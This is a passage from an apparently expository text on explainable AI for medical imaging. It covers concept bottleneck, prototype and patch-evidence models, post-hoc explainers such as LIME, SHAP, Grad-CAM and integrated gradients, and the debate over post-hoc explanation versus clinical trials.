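Yes-or-no concepts are harder to handle because f usually receives a logit for each one, an unbounded number that the logistic function converts into a probability. So the clinician's "absent" has to be converted into a logit. Koh and colleagues use the 5th percentile of that concept's logits in the training data for "absent" and the 95th percentile for "present".

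Suppose a bottleneck model rates a lung nodule on three concepts and f is a weighted sum. The logit for spiculation is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. The radiologist looks at the scan and decides that the supposed spikes are a blood vessel passing behind the nodule. If the 5th percentile for spiculation is −3.0, the correction works out as follows:

| Concept | Logit | Weight | Contribution | After correction |
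|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculation | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.76 | −2.40 |
| Irregular margin | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Calcification | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Constant | | | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | | | 1.80 | −2.36 |
| Probability of cancer | | | 0.86 | 0.09 |

The result depends on the stand-in value. If the 5th percentile were −1.5, the same correction would give a probability of 0.24. The correction also leaves the other scores unchanged, although the vessel may have distorted the network's score for the margin too.

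Koh and colleagues call their percentile rule ad hoc. They trained another bird model in which f received probabilities, so that a user could enter 0 or 1 directly. Corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

In the knee experiment, correcting just two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from concept values already recorded in the dataset, not from a radiologist, so the experiment doesn't show how well a clinician would choose what to correct. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept labels little influence on training by setting λ to 0.01, replacing the knee model's concept scores with the true values slightly increased the error.

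A user can inspect the step from concepts to prediction by changing any concept score and observing the effect. In the bird model, this step was a single linear layer, which people can read. In the knee model, it was itself a small three-layer network. Correcting concept scores was less effective when the knee model used a linear layer instead, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. The step from pixels to concept scores remains opaque in both models, and a score may carry information that its name does not describe, a problem known as concept leakage.

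### Tying concepts to image regions

A score of 0.90 for spiculation does not show where the spikes are. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, address this with GenCBM, which derives its concepts from an image generator. They train the generator together with an encoder that compresses an image into a code from which the generator can rebuild it. The loss penalises differences between the original and rebuilt images, and codes that are far from the average. Linear layers then convert the code into concept scores. For chest X-rays, GenCBM reports an abnormality if it detects at least one of 14 concepts, so anyone can check the last step.

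GenCBM locates a concept by changing the code in small steps along the direction that raises or lowers the concept's score, and the generator produces an image at each step. GenCBM subtracts the original reconstruction from each image to find which pixels changed, then marks those that rank among the most changed in at least five of the images. A clinician would see the marked region and could compare versions of the X-ray with more and less of the abnormality.

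GenCBM finds the region for a concept by probing the model after the prediction, much as a post-hoc explainer would, and the region plays no part in computing the concept score. Fang and colleagues nonetheless contrast these regions with post-hoc attribution. The map shows where the generator alters the picture, which may include features that merely tend to accompany the concept. Fang and colleagues take small steps to limit this problem. GenCBM predicted concepts about as well as the best of the other concept models in the comparison. The evidence for its regions is weaker because it consists of example images without a localisation score.

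CG-Mamba, a model for lung nodules, restricts the image before it computes the concepts. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, cut a small CT image into 64 square patches, which they call tokens. A gate gives each token a value between 0 and 1:

g = min(1, max(0, 1.2σ(s) − 0.1))

Here s is a score computed from the token and σ is the logistic function. The formula gives exactly 0 when σ(s) is at most 1/12, and the token is then closed. On new images, between 66% and 69% of tokens are closed. Six concept heads, for spiculation, margin, sphericity, lobulation, subtlety and texture, average the features of the open tokens. The malignancy score is a logistic function of only the six concept probabilities, so a radiologist can correct a concept as in other bottleneck models.

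Parveen and Zia train the network in two stages, then fit the final logistic function. In both stages, the loss combines errors in the concepts with penalties that control how many tokens stay open and whether they cover the nodule. The penalties use outlines of the nodule for half of the training patients.

Parveen and Zia prove that, for a fixed pattern of open and closed tokens, the contents of the closed tokens cannot affect the concept scores or the diagnosis. The proof depends on how Mamba, the type of network they use, processes a sequence. Mamba updates a running summary token by token, and a number called the step size controls how much each token changes the summary. Setting the step size to zero for closed tokens is not enough to exclude them, because a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it, so a closed token can still affect the summary through its neighbours.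 CG-Mamba therefore sets closed tokens to zero before the convolution and gives them no weight in the concept averages.

In 15 trained models, Parveen and Zia replaced the closed tokens with extreme noise while holding the gates fixed, and the outputs did not change at all. Without the mask before the convolution, the logit for malignancy changed by as much as 5.02.

The guarantee holds only if the gates stay fixed. They depend on the image, so different content in a closed token could open it. When Parveen and Zia replaced the closed tokens with air in an earlier version of the model and recomputed the gates, all the closed tokens reopened. The open tokens also reveal little about the reasons for a diagnosis. When Parveen and Zia trained a model on randomly shuffled labels, its gate maps resembled the real model's as closely as two real models' maps resembled each other. The gates had learned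 where the nodule was from the outlines. A radiologist can therefore use the map to see what the model could have relied on, but not why it classified the nodule as malignant. Adding the gates to the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

### Prototype networks

Prototype networks explain a prediction by its similarity to cases learned in training. Rudin co-wrote both of the papers that established the design. The first, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, uses an encoder to turn an image into a list of numbers, z, which one can think of as a point in space. The network also learns several points called prototypes. It measures the squared distance from z to each prototype, and a weighted sum of these distances gives the score for each class. The loss has four terms:

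L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E penalises wrong predictions, and R penalises errors when a decoder rebuilds the image from z. R₁ pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, while R₂ pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. The decoder can also draw the prototypes, so a user can see which ones the new image resembles. With 15 prototypes, the network classified 99.22% of handwritten digits correctly, against 99.23% for a conventional network.

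The decoder did not produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs, and comparing whole images is too crude when a diagnosis depends on one small area. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, solved both problems with ProtoPNet, whose prototypes represent parts of images. A conventional image network first converts the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of feature lists. For each prototype, ProtoPNet finds the grid cell at the smallest distance d and computes a similarity:

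similarity = log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, reducing the squared distance from 1 to 0.1 raises the similarity from 0.69 to 2.40. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the similarities. In the bird experiments, each class had ten prototypes of its own.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the image network and the prototypes to minimise

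L = cross-entropy + λ₁·Clst + λ₂·Sep

where cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. Clst is the average squared distance between each image's best-matching cell and the nearest prototype of its own class. Sep is minus the same quantity for prototypes of other classes, so training pushes these away. In the second stage, each prototype moves to the nearest cell from a training image of its class. From then on it corresponds to part of a real image and needs no decoder. Chen and colleagues prove that this does not change the network's confident, correct predictions if the moves are small enough. The last stage adjusts the final weights and drives most of those between a prototype and other classes towards zero, so that the network does not reason mainly by exclusion.

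For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet matched the head to a prototype head with a similarity score of 6.499 and the wing to a prototype wing with a score of 4.392. IAIA-BL, a later prototype network, produces the same sort of display for mammograms, in which a radiologist would see areas of the scan next to areas from earlier patients' scans.

Anyone can redo the sum once the similarities are known, but nobody can inspect how the image network places the patches in space, which determines what counts as similar. Two patches may be close because of their shape or their brightness. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method just to explain ProtoPNet's prototypes. The highlighted areas are also approximate. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws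 a box around the highest 5% of values, but a cell in a deep network can depend on pixels far outside that box.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

A BagNet avoids this last problem by limiting how much of the image can affect each score. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, adapted it to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the retina. Their sparse BagNet gives every patch of 33 × 33 pixels in a retinal photograph a score for each class. The scores form an evidence map A, and their average is the logit for the class:

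logit = (1/N²) Σ Aᵢⱼ

where N² is the number of overlapping patches. The original BagNet averaged the features of all patches first and applied a linear layer afterwards. Since both steps are sums, Djoumessi and colleagues could swap them without changing the result, and the evidence for each patch became visible.

Suppose a map has 100 patches, of which three score 80, 50 and 20 for disease and the rest score 0. The disease logit is 1.5, so if the "healthy" logit is 0, the probability of disease is 0.82. Without the strongest patch, the disease logit would be 0.7 and the probability 0.67.

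Without further constraints, the maps are cluttered with positive and negative scores. The loss therefore includes an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of all scores in all classes:

L = cross-entropy + λ Σ|Aᵢⱼ|

A patch with a score of +50 and another with −50 cancel out in the average but add 100 to the penalty. Training therefore removes evidence that cancels, and it also pushes weak scores to zero.

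*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for clinicians that showed ophthalmologists the prediction, its confidence and up to 12 boxes around the patches with the most evidence. The averaging of patch scores is fully open to inspection, but the network that produces each score is not, although a doctor can look at such a small patch and judge whether it contains a lesion. Unlike CG-Mamba's gates, the patch boundaries do not depend on the image, so changes elsewhere in the photograph cannot alter a patch's score.

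The design suits diseases whose signs are small and scattered. When Djoumessi and colleagues trained it to grade severity, the sparse model never recognised grade 3 and usually classified it as grade 2. They suggest that the architecture cannot detect the larger lesions of the advanced grades. The penalty must have contributed, because the same network without it recognised 52% of grade 3 cases from patches of the same size.

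*A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with attention layers, which exchange information between distant parts of the image. The model still averages an evidence map, and its sparse version located signs of diabetic retinopathy more precisely than the plain BagNet. However, a score at one location may now reflect other parts of the image. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, similarly aim to make standard black-box networks for medical images self-explaining.

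### Interpreters trained beside a predictor

The designs above all restrict how the network reaches its prediction. FLINT leaves the predictor unrestricted and trains a second model, the interpreter, along with it. In the design of Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2021), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, the predictor f is an ordinary deep network. The interpreter g takes the activations of some of f's hidden layers and passes them through a small network that computes a list of attributes, Φ(x). These resemble SENN's learned concepts. A linear layer with weights W then makes the interpreter's own prediction:

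g(x) = softmax(WᵀΦ(x))

The full loss is

L = L_pred + βL_of + γL_if + δL_cd

L_pred is the predictor's usual loss, and L_of penalises differences between the outputs of f and g. L_if makes the attributes retain enough information to rebuild the image. L_cd encourages the interpreter to use few attributes for each image but different ones across images, because otherwise it could learn one attribute per class and explain nothing. Introducing all the terms at once often made training fail, so Parekh and colleagues start with L_pred and L_if and add the others over the next two passes through the data.

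FLINT's explanation lists the attributes that matter most. FLINT multiplies each attribute's activation by its weight for the predicted class, then divides the result by the largest such product in absolute value. Contributions of 1.8, −0.3 and 0.3 would become 1.00, −0.17 and 0.17, and with a threshold of 0.2 the user would see only the first. FLINT illustrates each attribute with a few training images that activate it strongly, and with versions of those images altered to activate it even more.

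FLINT is a side-branch design because its official prediction comes from f, which remains a black box, while everything in g after the attributes can be inspected. Parekh and colleagues require the two outputs to match before they use g to explain f. They treat a disagreement as a possible reason to doubt the prediction, which is a useful warning for a clinician. Agreement does not prove that g explains f correctly, since two models can reach the same output for different reasons. The interpreter can also be trained on a finished network, which makes FLINT a post-hoc explainer.

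Elton's proposal for self-explaining AI also allows the predictor to remain a black box. It lists requirements but does not specify an architecture or loss. The system should give an explanation with each decision and a confidence level for both. It should also have a "warning light" that alerts the user when a case falls outside the range of the training data. A radiologist might then see a diagnosis with 90% confidence and an explanation with 60%, and know to check the scan more carefully. The mechanism behind the decision would still be hidden, so the value of the explanation's confidence level depends on whether anyone can measure how well the explanation matches that mechanism.

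## The case for explaining a model after training

A hospital that wants a concept bottleneck model or a prototype network has to collect data, then train and test the new model from scratch. If the hospital already has a model that performs well, it can avoid that work by using a post-hoc explainer.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and argued that an explainer should work on any model. Many of the most accurate models were not interpretable, and a general explainer would also work on models not yet invented and let engineers compare very different models in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came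 from the message headers. A second classifier, trained without many of these words, did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Using the explanations, people with no training in machine learning could usually identify the second classifier as the better one, even though the first was more accurate on held-out posts.

Leaving the model unchanged also avoids a possible loss of accuracy. An older method, CAM, produces heatmaps only for image networks whose last layers have a particular form. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that converting and retraining a standard network for CAM raised its error on ImageNet from 30.4% to 33.4%. The Grad-CAM method produces a similar heatmap from the original network, so the error stays at 30.4%.

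### LIME

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around that input. For an X-ray, it first divides the image into super-pixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. It then makes many copies of the image with random patches replaced by grey and runs the network on each copy. Finally, it looks for the weighted sum of patches that best reproduces the network's outputs, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. If z is an altered copy and z′ lists which patches it still contains (1) or lacks (0), LIME minimises

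Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f is the network, g is the weighted sum, and the total runs over all the copies. The importance of each copy is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original image x, and σ controls how quickly the importance falls with distance. LIME also limits the number of patches in the sum (to ten in one published example) so that a person can understand them.

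Suppose a model estimates the probability of pneumonia from two features, fever (A) and cough (B). It gives 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with fever alone, 0.2 with cough alone and 0.9 with both. The patient has both. If LIME gives the full record an importance of 1, each record with one symptom 0.5 and the empty record 0.25, the best fit is

g = −0.12 + 0.53 · fever + 0.43 · cough

For this patient the sum is 0.84, slightly less than the model's 0.9. The coefficients also depend on σ. As σ shrinks, they approach 0.7 for fever and 0.6 for cough, the amounts by which the probability falls when only that symptom is removed. LIME users choose σ themselves, so they can get different coefficients for the same model.

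Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this form cannot capture some behaviour. For instance, if a network labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no set of patches can show that the tint was responsible.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a starting value plus an effect for each feature. Their method, SHAP, sets these effects using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, describe a feature's Shapley value as the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

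With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Change due to fever (A) | Change due to cough (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| Cough first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.9 and 0.1. On their own, fever adds 0.2 and cough adds 0.1, so 0.5 of the increase comes from having both. The Shapley value splits this 0.5 equally between the two symptoms, but the explanation doesn't show the split. A doctor might think the probability would fall by 0.45 without the fever, but the model would give 0.2, a fall of 0.7.

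For M features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that no other effects of this additive form satisfy three conditions. The effects must add up to the prediction. A feature missing from the input must have an effect of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its effect must not fall. LIME's fit broke the first condition when it gave 0.84 instead of 0.9.

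The proof assumes that v(S) is known, but most models cannot run with features missing. SHAP defines v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. Software often fills in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. If a disease nearly always causes fever and cough together, this means running the model on patients with only one of the two symptoms, who are very rare.

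The number of combinations also doubles with every feature, and 20 image patches already give more than a million. Kernel SHAP, a faster version, runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does. It differs in the importance it gives to a combination of s features:

π = (M − 1)/[(M choose s) · s · (M − s)]

With four features, combinations of one or three get an importance of 0.25, and combinations of two get 0.125. The formula gives infinite importance to the empty and full combinations, so the fitted sum has to match the model exactly at both ends. In the pneumonia example, this change turns LIME's 0.53 and 0.43 into 0.45 and 0.35. The difference can be larger. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee tested a decision tree with ten features and found that LIME's weights could reverse the direction of an effect.

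### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network because it had to run the network on many altered copies of the image. Explanations based on derivatives are faster to compute because they can reuse training software's existing calculation of how the output responds to small changes inside the network.

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each map records where some pattern occurs. For a class such as pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes the class score y before softmax and calculates its derivative with respect to every cell of every map. It averages the derivatives over each map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, and then combines the maps:

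heatmap = ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₖAₖ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. In the lower right lung their values are 4 and 1, so the heatmap shows 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. At the shoulder their values are 1 and 5, which gives 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the heatmap shows 0. Evidence against the class therefore disappears from the picture. The heatmap is also coarse, only 14 × 14 cells in two common networks, so it can mark part of a lung but not the edge of a small nodule.

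Even a coarse map can reveal a shortcut. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search. Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added photographs of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the training set the same size, accuracy on the test photographs rose from 82% to 90%.

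Integrated gradients assigns a score to every pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to correct a weakness of plain derivatives, which can be zero even when a feature matters. For example, if a function equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 from then on, its derivative at x = 2 is 0, although raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients avoids this by following a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and adding up the derivatives along the way:

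IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores for all pixels add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline. Software approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of its value.

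SHAP and integrated gradients can disagree about the same model. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). On the straight path from baseline to input, the first number is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley value gives each number half, because whichever is changed from 0 to its input value second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. They had argued that a short list of reasonable conditions singles out integrated gradients, but other researchers found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) have since proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that each of four sets of conditions singles it out within a class of methods.

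Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to an existing network for grading diabetic retinopathy without altering it. In the retinal photograph they show, the scores concentrated on a few small areas that looked like lesions. In a network for predicting the activity of molecules, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores. This led them to discover that the network's architecture was not combining information about atoms and their bonds properly.

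### How common post-hoc methods are

Most studies of explainable AI in cancer imaging use post-hoc methods. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 that applied explainable AI to scans such as CT, MRI and mammograms. Of these, 305 (82.2%) used only post-hoc explanation, 21 (5.7%) used only models that are interpretable by design, and 45 (12.1%) combined the two.

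Just over half of the 305 post-hoc studies used visual methods such as Grad-CAM, and another 36.4% used feature scores, mostly from SHAP. Grad-CAM was more common than SHAP in mammography (19 studies to 3), but SHAP was more common in CT (50 to 29). In CT, SHAP is useful for models that work with tables of measurements taken from the scan.

Fotopoulos and colleagues attribute this dominance largely to convenience, since the methods are easy to add and work with many kinds of model. It does not show that researchers had established the methods' quality. Only 52% of all the studies reported any validation of the explanations, usually by asking experts whether they looked reasonable, which measures plausibility. Only 45 studies reported integrating the model into a clinical decision support system, so the figures reflect published research more than hospital use. The review also covered only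 two databases and may have missed work in computer science journals, where new self-explaining architectures often appear.

### The philosophical defence

Before Rudin argued that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, the developers of these methods had accepted much of that claim. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it fully describes the model. They concluded that it should at least accurately describe how the model behaves near the input being explained.

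*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can be valuable without replicating the model's reasoning, because it can give doctors a functional understanding of the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) explains functional understanding as knowing what something does without knowing how it does it. Hatherley and colleagues hold that a doctor who can predict how the output would change with a different input has some causal understanding of the model and can better judge how much weight to give it. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which post-hoc explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions.

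This is a good answer to Rudin, since a doctor can make such predictions without knowing any of the model's weights. But an explanation that helps the doctor make them is accurate about the model's behaviour, which is a kind of faithfulness. The argument shows that an explanation can give functional understanding without reproducing the model's mechanism, but not that it can do so while misdescribing the model.

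Hatherley and colleagues also point out that human experts often explain their judgements in ways that do not match how they reached them. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards. Such explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet doctors rely on them, so it is unclear why software should meet a higher standard.

The comparison with human experts is weaker when a network relies on shortcuts. When a radiologist gives a doubtful reason for a diagnosis, colleagues can still assume that the judgement came from looking at the lungs and from years of training, and they can ask further questions. A network may have used the hospital's marker on the image, which no radiologist would treat as evidence, so a reasonable-looking explanation from software does less to rule out a bad basis for the diagnosis.

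Hatherley and colleagues' last argument is that critics expect too much of a single tool. The black-box problem in medicine is several problems. Doctors need grounds for accepting a prediction, a way to detect bias and a way to resolve disagreements with the model, and different measures may help with each. Hatherley and colleagues would combine post-hoc explanations with information about the training data, the model's reliability and the cases where it is known to fail. To reduce overreliance, software could make doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction.

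Leblanc (2023) adds in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that interpretable models need post-hoc methods too. A short formula shows how the model calculates its answer, but not which training cases most influenced it or what change to a patient's record would reverse the prediction. So a hospital that followed Rudin's advice would still find some of these tools useful.

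Oh and Jin argue that even a perfect explanation of an accurate model would not show how the disease itself works, because a model can predict outcomes correctly without working the way the disease does. A heatmap that highlights an unfamiliar texture in the lung is no better evidence that the texture causes pneumonia than a heatmap centred on a hospital's marker is evidence that markers do, although the first inference is more tempting. Oh and Jin accept such findings as hypotheses if there is other evidence for them or a way to test them. Oh's earlier *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* likewise makes their scientific value depend on empirical testing.

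### When the model is wrong

An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when the model is wrong and the doctor needs to overrule it. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for pneumonia because of the hospital's marker, but the explainer highlights a hazy area in the lung. This does little damage if the patient has pneumonia, since the diagnosis is right anyway. But if the haze is a harmless old scar, the explanation gives the doctor a reason to accept a mistake.

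Average results can hide cases where explanations persuade doctors to accept wrong predictions. Suppose a model is right for 90 of 100 patients. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 80 of the correct predictions and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, making 86 correct decisions. If convincing explanations lead the doctor to accept every prediction, correct decisions rise to 90, but all ten of the model's errors get through instead of four. Anyone who defends post-hoc explanations as useful has to show that they help when the model is wrong, as well as on average. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with heatmaps were more likely to overrule wrong predictions.

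Ribeiro and colleagues tested this kind of case by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students knew about spurious correlations and the shortcut was easy to see, so doctors might do less well with a subtler one.

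The explanations helped because they were faithful about which parts of the image the classifier used. If LIME had highlighted the animals' faces, the students would have had less reason to doubt the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg's random heatmaps could help users despite being unfaithful only because the designer knew in advance when the model would err. Nobody in a hospital knows that, so an explanation there must reflect the model's actual behaviour to warn users of errors.

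Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations, and they concede a related problem in a footnote. A manager might reject a proposal by citing a real lack of money, when the true motive is to protect the manager's own role. The stated reason may be good, but it is a poor guide to what the manager will do, because the manager would still reject the proposal if money became available. Similarly, a radiologist who believes that the haze produced the 0.9 will expect a lower number once the haze clears. But if the marker produced it, the next film from the same hospital will get 0.9 again.

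Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a partial safeguard, which is to measure how closely LIME's weighted sum matches the network's outputs on the altered copies and show the result to the user. If the match is poor, the doctor would know not to rely on the explanation for this patient. The software can calculate the match without the correct diagnosis.

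## The case for clinical testing over explanation

Rudin and the defenders of post-hoc explanation disagree about where an explanation should come from, but both want doctors to have one. Supporters of clinical testing care more about how well a model works when doctors use it.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues agree with Rudin that a post-hoc explanation can only approximate a black-box model. Rudin concludes that hospitals should replace the black box with a model people can read, but Babic and colleagues would usually let them keep the black box, without an explanation, if it proves safe and effective.

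### Fool's gold

Babic and colleagues wrote when lawmakers were moving towards requiring explanations of algorithmic decisions. They call the apparent benefit of post-hoc explanation "fool's gold". It leaves the doctor with what they call "ersatz understanding", a feeling that the model makes sense even though the stated reasons may have nothing to do with the prediction.

They also doubt that such explanations help anyone work out who is responsible for a mistake. A hospital's software might use one network to find the lungs, another to find nodules and a third to grade them. If the software missed a cancer, an investigator would have to piece together a partial explanation of each network, and any of these explanations could point to the wrong cause.

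A legal requirement for explanations would also limit developers to selling models that a simpler model can imitate reasonably well. Babic and colleagues expect this limit to reduce accuracy for images and genetic sequences, though they accept that it would matter little for predictions based on a few well-defined entries in a patient's record.

They want regulators to rely more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and to measure how a model performs in the hands of its intended users. They would also let doctors change the inputs and see how the output responds. This resembles post-hoc explanation, since LIME also runs the model on altered inputs, but LIME then fits a simpler model to the outputs, while the doctor would see the outputs themselves.

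Babic and colleagues make an exception for models that allocate scarce resources. If software decided which patients with kidney damage could use a limited number of dialysis machines, fairness would require clear rules set in advance, so they would choose a readable model even if it were less accurate. For software that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they put accuracy first.

### Decisions about one patient

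*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) makes a narrower argument. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the claim that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not decide whether to accept its prediction for one patient. Doctors often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for that patient, so they fall back on intuition.

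Heatmaps need to be more reliable when a doctor uses them to assess a patient than when an engineer uses them to look for flaws in a model. An engineer who found the hospital's marker highlighted in 300 of 1,000 heatmaps would have good reason to suspect a shortcut, even if some of the heatmaps were wrong. A doctor has only one heatmap for the patient, and it may be wrong.

Ghassemi and colleagues also object that there is no reliable way to tell whether an explanation describes how the model handled a particular patient or how it works in general, as McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022) report in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*. McCradden and colleagues add that some bad explanations are easy to spot, such as a heatmap for a collapsed lung that highlights the shoulder. But if software predicts a high risk of suicide and gives "history of suicidality"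 as the reason, a psychiatrist has no objective way to check whether that history matters to the patient's present state.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mostly to images. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. Entries in a health record, such as blood glucose, have clear meanings, so a doctor can judge whether they are sensible reasons for a prediction. This is an advantage, but the doctor still has to trust that the explainer has correctly identified the entries the model used.

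### The comparison with drugs

Babic and colleagues compare medical AI with prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but they trust it because regulators approved it and other experts use and scrutinise it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood.

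Some supporters of clinical testing go further and argue that convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

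On this view, measured accuracy is a better guide than a plausible reason wherever knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine. Choosing a less accurate model because it is readable can also harm patients. Suppose a screening programme includes 1,000 people with cancer. A black-box model that detects 90% of the cancers misses 100, while a readable model that detects 87% misses 130. Anyone who prefers the readable model has to show that its readability prevents at least as much harm as the 30 extra missed cancers cause.

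### Which arguments apply to self-explaining networks

Babic and colleagues exempt interpretable models from their main criticism, but their examples are linear models and classification trees, and they assume that requiring interpretability would mean giving up deep learning. Self-explaining networks don't fit neatly into either category. In a concept bottleneck model whose last step is a weighted sum, a doctor can check how the concept scores produce the diagnosis, so that step is not a rationalisation. But a doctor who reads that spiculation scored 0.90 may feel that the diagnosis makes sense without knowing what in the image produced the score. The criticism that explanations provide only ersatz understanding applies fully to side-branch networks, because their explanations need not be connected to the prediction.

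Ghassemi and colleagues' worry about general explanations applies less to SENN, because it computes new coefficients for each patient and uses them in the prediction. The doctor still needs intuition to judge whether a learned concept means what it seems to mean.

The comparison with drugs applies to every model, even a short formula. Caruana and colleagues studied hospital records of pneumonia in which patients with asthma died less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model trained on such records learns that asthma lowers the risk of death. This correctly predicts who will die under the usual care, but it would be dangerous to use it to decide who can safely go home. A readable formula would show the negative weight for asthma, and a careless reader might conclude that asthma protects against pneumonia. Supporters of testing therefore want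 developers to state which decision a model is for and to test it on that decision.

The same example shows why testing may not be enough. A test on past records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because patients with asthma died less often in those records too. A trial in which the model helped choose who went to intensive care might have revealed it, but only after some patients had gone without care they needed. Someone who saw the negative weight could have stopped the model before the trial.

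### What testing can miss

Cinà and colleagues argue that testing and explanation can be used together. They agree that explanations cannot replace rigorous evaluation, but think explanations can make trials more efficient. Trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date. Developers could use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before running a trial.

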